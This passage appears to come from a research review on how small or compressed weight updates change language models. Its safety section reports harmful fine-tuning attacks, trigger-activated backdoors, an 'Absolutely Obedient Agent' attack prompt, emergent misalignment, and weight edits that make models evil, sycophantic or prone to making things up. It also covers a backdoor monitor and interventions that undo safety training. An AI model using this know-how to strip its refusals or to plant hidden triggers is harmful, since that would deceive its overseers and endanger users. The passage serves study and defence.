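The first two models had already been through post-training. The third appears to be the version without instruction tuning. With 196 parameters, it recovered only 29% of its gain, compared with 87% for the 7B Instruct model, though the third model also had more to gain. This suggests that the tiny updates work partly because earlier post-training had already made some of the needed changes.

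The number of parameters needed to adapt a model also depends on its pre-training. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and with fewer than five parameters Llama barely improved. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training. They suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that RL changed only its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

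The earlier tests covered only mathematics, but Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the approach to programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained an ordinary LoRA adapter with RL, trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it, and rounded the TinyLoRA adapter's parameters. The tiny adapters kept 84–97% of the larger ones' accuracy and were on average 14,796 times as compressible. As with the intrinsic dimension results, these percentages are of total accuracy, which includes what the model could do before training, so the tiny adapters kept a smaller share of the gain from RL.

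Zhu and colleagues wanted short updates because an update of a few hundred bits can't memorise the answers to thousands of problems. If it does well on them, it must have picked up something that also works on new ones. When the model writes many answers to each of m training problems, their guarantee is roughly that accuracy on new problems is lower than on the training problems by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C + \ln (2/\epsilon)}{2m}}$$

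where C is the size of the update in bits and ε is the probability that the guarantee fails. For an update of 208 bits, 10,000 problems and ε = 5%, this comes to 9 percentage points. For the 6.5 billion sign bits of BitDelta it comes to many times 100, which guarantees nothing. In all four areas, the accuracy that Zhu and colleagues could guarantee was higher than the base model's.

### Task complexity

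Parameters, training examples and prompts are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put them on one scale by treating each as part of a computer program. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ the weights of a model. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program P that can use the model and reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{ \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \}$$

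The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many tasks, a short program with access to a pre-trained model reaches a high score, while a program without the model would have to be very long to do so. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report how the score rises with program length and don't set a cutoff for what counts as short.

Critics of the hypothesis had pointed out that models keep improving with more fine-tuning examples, whereas the hypothesis implies that a few should be enough. Including the target score helps settle this older dispute. Both sides can be right, because a few kilobytes may be enough to reach 70% on a task, while reaching 95% takes far more.

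No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the study builds programs in three ways and measures them in bits.

- A program can contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. The model itself compresses the examples, using a method called arithmetic coding, in which a token to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.015.
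- It can contain a finished adapter, at 16 bits per parameter or fewer.
- It can contain a compressed prompt, with a few worked examples and perhaps an explanation of the task.

The program's length includes the Python script but not standard software libraries. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training data for medium lengths and adapters for the longest. The table shows some results for models after the main stage of pre-training. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

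| Model | Task | Score | Program length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 78.4% | about 1.2 million |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | 5 million |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 34.43 BLEU | 3,992 |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 68.5% | 25 million |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% | 50 billion |

Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 BLEU on translation. All three models came close to their best IFEval results with little more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB.

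The script for a program with a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program is of this kind, as its length suggests, its prompt takes only about 650 bits, and that prompt raised the score to 72.2%. A prompt that short can't teach a model arithmetic. Olmo3-32B must already have been able to solve most of these problems, and it scored low without a prompt mainly because it lacked instructions on how to respond. The recovered gains in earlier sections therefore partly depend on how the testers prompted the base model.

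### The size of the training data as a limit

The objection to BitDelta described at the start comes from this way of counting. For SmolLM3, one bit per weight is about 3 × 10⁹ bits. The largest training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used, 395,000 mathematics questions with answers, compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, roughly a hundredth as many.

They write that BitDelta's results "understate the amount of information that fine-tuning adds", but their comparison implies the opposite. The size of a compressed delta is an upper limit on that information, unless compression lost part of what fine-tuning added, which they don't argue here. The dataset shows that, for fine-tuning on these questions, BitDelta's one bit per weight is at least a hundred times too high. They presumably meant that such results overstate the information, or understate how superficial fine-tuning is.

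The figure for the dataset looks reasonable. Biderman and colleagues report that the same collection has 103 million tokens, so it compresses to about 0.3 bits per token. That is less than the usual one bit, probably because the collection is mostly reworded versions of the same problems.

However, the comparison gives a different result for a real assistant. SmolLM3's developers used 37.5 billion different tokens in post-training. At one bit per token, that is 3.75 × 10¹⁰ bits, over twelve times as much as one bit per weight. At 0.3 bits per token, it is still nearly four times as much. Olmo 3's developers used 45 billion tokens in post-training, which at one bit each is more than six bits per weight for the 7B model.

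For these assistants, a compressed delta would give a tighter limit than the training data if it keeps the model's behaviour. *D-QRELO* showed in its tests that one bit per weight often isn't enough for heavily trained models, but that about two bits kept most of the gain. For a model like SmolLM3, two bits per weight would be 6 × 10⁹ bits, still well below the size of the training data. The objection to BitDelta therefore holds for fine-tuning on a single small dataset but not for current post-training.

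### What post-training saves

Another result in the same study counts against the idea that post-training adds almost nothing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated their measurements on the post-trained models. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and one of 25 million bits on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores, because the weights already contained what a longer program would otherwise have had to supply.

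The difference, about 5 million bits (600 kilobytes) for mathematics, gives a rough idea of what post-training contributed to this one task. Both lengths are upper limits, so the true difference could be smaller. The post-training data also included questions derived from the GSM8K training set and exercises based on IFEval's rules, so the assistants had been trained for these particular tests.

The largest figure in the study, 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 on GSM8K, is much less meaningful. It is about the size of the whole model, 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the best score probably came from full fine-tuning, with every weight stored in the program. By the study's own argument against BitDelta, a program could repeat that training from about 3 × 10⁷ bits of data. Reaching a base model's best score then takes only a few megabytes, and the figure runs to gigabytes because the result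 is stored inefficiently.

But none of the short programs brought the base model near the assistant's level. With them, the SmolLM3 base model scored at most 58.4% on GSM8K and 49.6% on IFEval, compared with 82.8% and 70.5% after post-training. The study therefore doesn't establish a small upper limit on the information needed to turn the base model into the assistant. The only upper limits available are the sizes of the post-training data and the compressed delta, both billions of bits. The true number may be far smaller, but nobody has found a program that shows it.

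The figures in kilobytes also cover one task at a time, while an assistant has to handle thousands. If a thousand tasks each took a million bits and had nothing in common, they would take a billion bits. The actual total should be much lower because real tasks overlap a great deal. Learning to answer in the right format, for example, helps with nearly all of them. Measuring that overlap would require a program that reaches the assistant's scores on many tests at once.

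## Safety behaviour after compression and after very small updates

Few tests of compressed deltas measure whether an assistant still refuses dangerous requests. In those that do, harmful behaviour often changes far more than task scores. Other experiments use tiny updates instead of compressed ones, and show that a change of a few kilobytes can make a well-behaved assistant behave badly.

### Compressing a harmful fine-tune

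In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four assistants (Llama 2-7B Chat, Llama 2-13B Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct) to misbehave. They then used BitDelta, which a different group had invented, to compress the delta between each assistant and its harmful version, leaving the assistant's own weights at full precision.

One attack trained each model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. GPT-4 then graded the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The test used two system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One told the model to be helpful and always carry out instructions, and the other told it that it was an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". The last column applies the recovered-gain formula to harm, so 0% means compression removed all the harm the attack had added.

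| Model | System prompt | Before attack | After attack | After compression | Added harm kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B Chat | Helpful | 1.10 | 3.34 | 1.13 | 1% |
| Llama 2-7B Chat | Obedient | 1.01 | 3.86 | 1.50 | 17% |
| Llama 2-13B Chat | Helpful | 1.01 | 3.69 | 1.46 | 17% |
| Llama 2-13B Chat | Obedient | 1.03 | 3.68 | 2.12 | 41% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Helpful | 2.87 | 4.68 | 4.20 | 73% |
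| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Obedient | 3.29 | 4.69 | 4.18 | 64% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Helpful | 1.88 | 1.95 | 1.92 | – |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Obedient | 1.39 | 2.93 | 1.33 | −4% |

Rounding all the weights of the attacked models to fewer bits hardly changed the scores, so the effect comes from compressing the delta and not from low precision in general. Mistral benefited least from delta compression. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute this to its developers relying on a system prompt for safety, which left little safety training in the weights for compression to restore.

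The exact numbers should be treated with caution because two of them conflict. For Llama 2-7B Chat with the "obedient" prompt, the paper reports an average grade of 3.86 after the attack, but only 27% of answers graded above 3. An average of 3.86 requires at least 43% of answers to score above 3. Both measures still fall sharply after compression in the Llama models, so the direction of the result is clear.

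They also trained backdoors into the models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on. After five passes through the training data, the trigger made Llama 2-13B Chat give harmful answers to 65% of harmful requests, and compression reduced this to 1%. The figure fell from 76% to 16% for Qwen, but only from 66% to 64% for Mistral.

Another backdoor, a harmless one, made the model begin its answer with the sentence "This answer has been watermarked." With the trigger present, Llama 2-7B Chat did this 95% of the time before compression and 9% of the time after. Compression therefore weakened what the models had just learned whether or not it was harmful, although in most of these experiments it was.

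Compression didn't weaken everything equally. Liu, Sun and colleagues checked usefulness with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They describe the loss on most models as under 10%, but that is a share of the total score rather than of the gain from training. Training Llama 2-7B Chat on 2,000 ordinary instructions raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 63.9%, and compression lowered it to 57.6%, so the compressed model kept 60% of the gain. The 13B model kept 46%.

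Training the 7B model on the harmful examples also raised its TriviaQA accuracy from 48.2% to 56.0%, perhaps because it learned to answer more directly. Compression kept 62% of that gain but only 1% of the harm in the first row of the table. The TriviaQA score alone would not have shown that compression removed nearly all of the harm.

One possible reason is that refusing is close to an either-or choice. Suppose an assistant's logit for "Sorry" is 5 higher than its logit for "Sure", and harmful training shifts the balance by 7, so "Sure" leads by 2. If compression keeps 64% of that shift, the balance moves by only about 4.5, and "Sorry" leads by 0.5. A model that always writes the more likely word then goes back to refusing, even though most of the change survived. If so, finer compression should restore the harmful behaviour. In the 13B model, raising the delta to two or three bits per weight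 restored most of the TriviaQA accuracy and made the attacks slightly more successful.

### When the delta holds the safety training

Developers who use BitDelta to save storage usually measure the delta from the base model. The delta then includes the assistant's safety training, so weakening it in the same way would push the model back towards a base model that often complies with harmful requests. The name "safety keeper" therefore fits only when the delta is measured from a model that is already safe.

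Liu, Sun and colleagues did not test this case. The nearest evidence is compressed models' mixed results on TruthfulQA and SafetyBench, but neither benchmark measures whether a model refuses requests.

A direct test would compress the weight delta between a base model and the assistant trained from it, then count how often the resulting model refuses harmful requests. It would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, because a damaged model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

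### What a change to the output layer can reproduce

Another approach is to restrict where the change happens instead of compressing the delta. A model's output layer turns its final internal state into a logit for each possible next token. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* describes an experiment that trained only this layer of a Llama 2 base model to imitate the chat model's token probabilities. The paper calls whatever this training can reproduce "superficial", because the change can affect which token the model picks but not how it processes the preceding text.

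The table compares this with URIAL, a prompt containing a few example answers, and with LIMA-style fine-tuning, both of which need fewer resources. The harmful answers are responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Version | Harmful answers, 7B / 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B / 13B | GSM8K, 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% / 80% | 34% / 23% | 3.7% / 6.6% |
| With URIAL prompt | 7% / 5% | 41% / 50% | 4.9% / 17.7% |
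| With LIMA fine-tuning | 84% / 82% | 42% / 51% | 5.8% / 11.4% |
| With new output layer | 0% / 0% | 66% / 55% | 14.0% / 22.6% |
| Chat model | 0% / 0% | 68% / 71% | 23.0% / 32.4% |

On this test, the new output layer reproduced all of the chat model's safety. An output layer can refuse harmful requests while answering ordinary questions only if the base model's internal state already differs between the two. This is good evidence that pre-training had taught the model to recognise harmful requests and that safety training mostly taught it to refuse them. However, AdvBench requests are blatantly harmful, and borderline ones may need more than a new output layer.

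LIMA-style fine-tuning made the models slightly more harmful, which is another reason not to treat LIMA's success in conversation as evidence about safety.

By the paper's calculation, the new output layer supplied 78% of the chat models' improvement on TruthfulQA but only 58% on GSM8K, a test of mathematics. In one problem about the price of pastries, the modified base model followed the same orderly steps as the chat model but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, while the chat model got the correct total of $694.

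Even the 58% may be too high. In BitDelta's tests, the same two base models scored 13.6% and 22.7% on GSM8K without any change to their weights, almost exactly what the new output layer achieved here. The base scores probably differ because the testers prompted the models differently. If so, the output layer supplied only what a better prompt would have, and the chat models' real improvement in mathematics is only the part of the gain that the output layer did not reproduce.

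The experiment also doesn't measure how much information alignment takes, whether the remainder after changing the output layer is small or large. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits in a program that adapts a model, and by that measure the new output layer is a long program and not a very good one. Llama 2-7B has 32,000 tokens and internal states of 4,096 numbers, so a full change to this layer has 131 million entries and takes 2.1 billion bits. A prompt has to fit into the model's 4,096-token window, which limits it to about 61,000 bits, yet the URIAL prompt alone cut harmful answers from 66% to 7%.

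Their figures in kilobytes don't show how much information it takes to make a model safe either, because none of their tasks tested safety. They call models "adapted" rather than "aligned" to a task to avoid confusion with AI safety.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* reports a related experiment on restoring safety behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2-7B Chat to take on a new, obedient identity raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 96%. A linear correction to the model's logits, learned earlier from the original base and chat models, brought the rate down to 8%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 46.6% to 45.6%. The URIAL prompt, which had worked well on the base model, left the rate of harmful answers at 93%. The fine-tuning had evidently removed the model's habit of refusing harmful requests but not its ability to recognise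 them.

### A small dataset against a large one

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use compression in a different sense to explain why alignment is so easy to undo. A language model can compress text by predicting it, so they describe training as fitting one compressor to two collections of text, a huge one from pre-training and a small one from alignment. They deduce that further fine-tuning worsens the fit to the alignment data far more than the fit to the pre-training data, potentially by orders of magnitude.

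A simplified case shows where such a ratio can come from. Let the pre-training data have n₁ tokens and the alignment data n₂, and let L₁ and L₂ be the average number of bits per token that the model needs for each. If training has minimised the total, n₁L₁ + n₂L₂, the two gradients balance:

$$n_1 \nabla L_1 + n_2 \nabla L_2 = 0$$

For any small change d in the weights, this gives

$$\langle \nabla L_2, d \rangle = -\frac{n_1}{n_2} \langle \nabla L_1, d \rangle$$

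If pre-training used a thousand times as many tokens as alignment training, a weight change that improves the fit to the pre-training data by 0.001 bits per token worsens the fit to the alignment data by 1 bit per token. Each token in the small alignment dataset had a strong influence on the weights, and a slight change to them undoes much of that dataset's effect.

Real training doesn't meet the assumption exactly, since developers usually run post-training last and don't minimise a total over both collections. But Ji and colleagues also observed the pattern in experiments. When they fine-tuned aligned models further, performance first fell quickly towards that of the pre-trained model, then declined much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pre-trained on more data.

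This argument is about how firmly alignment holds rather than how much it changed the model, since even a large change can be easy to undo.

### One adapter and broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers first reported it in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. Later that year, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated that experiment in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026).

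Researchers trained a rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an assistant with 14 billion weights. Even on one of the largest matrices in this model's layers, such an adapter has only about 19,000 numbers, or 300,000 bits. The researchers then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model grade the answers. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for agreement with human values. Misaligned answers increased sharply once training began.

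The effect was also fragile. As few as 40 examples of sound financial advice removed most of it. At first, the model then seemed immune to a second round of risky advice, but the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice misaligned the model again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed, because superficial features of the training data affect it so strongly.

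That fragility is a reason not to treat the change as deep or permanent, but the change wasn't small while it lasted. The model gave harmful answers to innocent questions that had nothing to do with its training. StrongREJECT, a standard test of how models respond to harmful requests, showed no strong sign of the problem, because the model handled those requests much as it had before.

Making the update smaller doesn't consistently strengthen *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reports the effect in a 32-billion-weight coding model after training adapters in just one layer, and it was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) reports tests of ranks from 2 to 512, in which misalignment peaked at about 50. Its hypothesis is that a small adapter lacks the capacity to teach the model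 specifically when to write insecure code, so training makes the whole model malicious instead, which requires less capacity. These results were noisy and depended on a handful of questions, and models with high-rank adapters also became misaligned, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

### What the largest directions contain

If fine-tuning adds a new behaviour, the largest components of the weight delta may reveal it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use this idea to build a monitor that doesn't need the training data. In each layer, they apply singular value decomposition to the deltas of two matrices and keep the top 20 output directions of each. While the model runs, the monitor records how closely the model's internal states align with each direction and flags any value outside the range seen so far.

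They tested nine combinations of backdoor and training method. In eight, the monitor caught at least 93% of the responses in which a trigger had switched on the backdoor. In the ninth it caught only 67%, which they attribute to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges. False alarms stayed below 1%. The monitor was less reliable on models trained to "unlearn" a subject, where it caught between 36% and 95% of the relevant responses.

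In one backdoored model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth largest in its matrix's delta, so truncating that delta to rank 10 would have deleted it. Other directions may carry the same signal, but truncation can remove a component that affects safety even when the component is too small to change benchmark scores.

The directions can also be used to reverse training, and in two models this recovered abilities that training had hidden instead of deleting. Zhong and Raghunathan removed some of the directions from the internal states of a model that had unlearned hazardous biology, and it regained 77% of its original score on that subject. In a model with special training against harmful requests, the same kind of intervention, together with a short addition to the prompt, raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82.1%.

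They then examined ordinary assistants. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions responded to text with emoji, compared with one or two in the OLMo and Llama models. On 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But the number of directions related to a topic doesn't correspond to the amount of training data on it. Mathematics made up about 5% to 8% of the OLMo training examples they sampled, but only 15 of OLMo's directions related to it, and the model was poor at mathematics.

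### Adding and subtracting traits

Weight arithmetic adds a delta to a model's weights or subtracts it from them. Researchers usually fine-tune a model to show a trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then subtract the resulting delta from another copy of the model to suppress the trait. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) do this without fine-tuning in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*.

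They prompt the model to show a trait and to avoid it, and record its average internal state in each case. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction s. For a weight matrix W with singular values σᵢ and input directions vᵢ, and an average input μ, they add a multiple of the rank-1 matrix

$$s \left( \sum_i \text{sign}(\mu^{\top} v_i)\, \sigma_i v_i \right)^{\top}$$

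The signs ensure that the average input μ pushes the output towards s, because multiplying the matrix by μ gives s times the sum Σσᵢ|μᵀvᵢ|, and that sum can't be negative. The matrix also has the same norm as W, so the chosen multiple sets the size of the edit relative to the original weights.

The table shows two assistants before and after edits that strengthen a trait. A language model graded the traits from 0 to 100.

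| Model | Trait | Trait score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Evil | 0 → 63.3 | 68.3 → 68.3 | 77.1 → 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Making things up | 17.0 → 98.6 | 68.3 → 68.1 | 77.1 → 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 3.6 → 94.6 | 68.3 → 68.2 | 77.1 → 74.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Evil | 0 → 62.0 | 71.8 → 71.8 | 78.5 → 79.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Making things up | 11.5 → 99.8 | 71.8 → 70.7 | 78.5 → 74.2 |
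| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 4.4 → 89.8 | 71.8 → 71.8 | 78.5 → 77.5 |

The MMLU scores did not reveal that one of these models had turned malicious. Subtracting the same matrices reduced the unwanted traits. When Perin and colleagues prompted the Llama model to be evil, subtraction lowered its score for that trait from 95.4 to 0.5. When they prompted it to be sycophantic, the score fell from 92.1 to 14.6. The effects were much smaller on tests unlike the questions used to build the edits. On TruthfulQA, for instance, adding the tendency to make things up lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 35.0%, and subtracting it raised accuracy to 39.2%.

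The traits overlap. Subtracting the direction for making things up also lowered the Llama model's evil score from 95.4 to 26.2. Edits made from fine-tuned deltas have similar side effects. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports that subtracting a personality trait reversed it but also made the model fall back on disclaimers about being an AI, apparently because the delta also contained general conversational habits. According to *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), subtracting toxicity lowers performance on knowledge and reasoning unless one first separates out the part of the delta shared with other tasks.

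### Few bits and small changes in behaviour

The success of such small edits supports the view that fine-tuning selects from what a model already contains. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people from text by and about them. If it could imitate a million distinct characters, specifying one would take only 20 bits. Perin and colleagues give the strongest evidence for this view, since they derive the direction for each trait from the model's internal states, without training the model on examples of the trait.

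Both they and Rao and colleagues worked with assistants, not base models, so some of what the edits brought out could have come from post-training, although developers are unlikely to have taught their assistants to be evil on purpose. These results also don't show that every ability is already present and only needs to be selected. The mathematics that the new output layer couldn't reproduce is probably an exception.

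Selection also explains why a small weight change doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. If a 20-bit update can select a helpful character, another of the same size can select a malicious one, so the number of bits doesn't measure how much behaviour changes or whether it improves.

A developer who receives a fine-tuned model therefore still has to test it, even if its weights changed very little, and the choice of tests matters. MMLU missed the evil models, and StrongREJECT largely missed the one trained on bad financial advice. Harmless questions far from the training data exposed that model.
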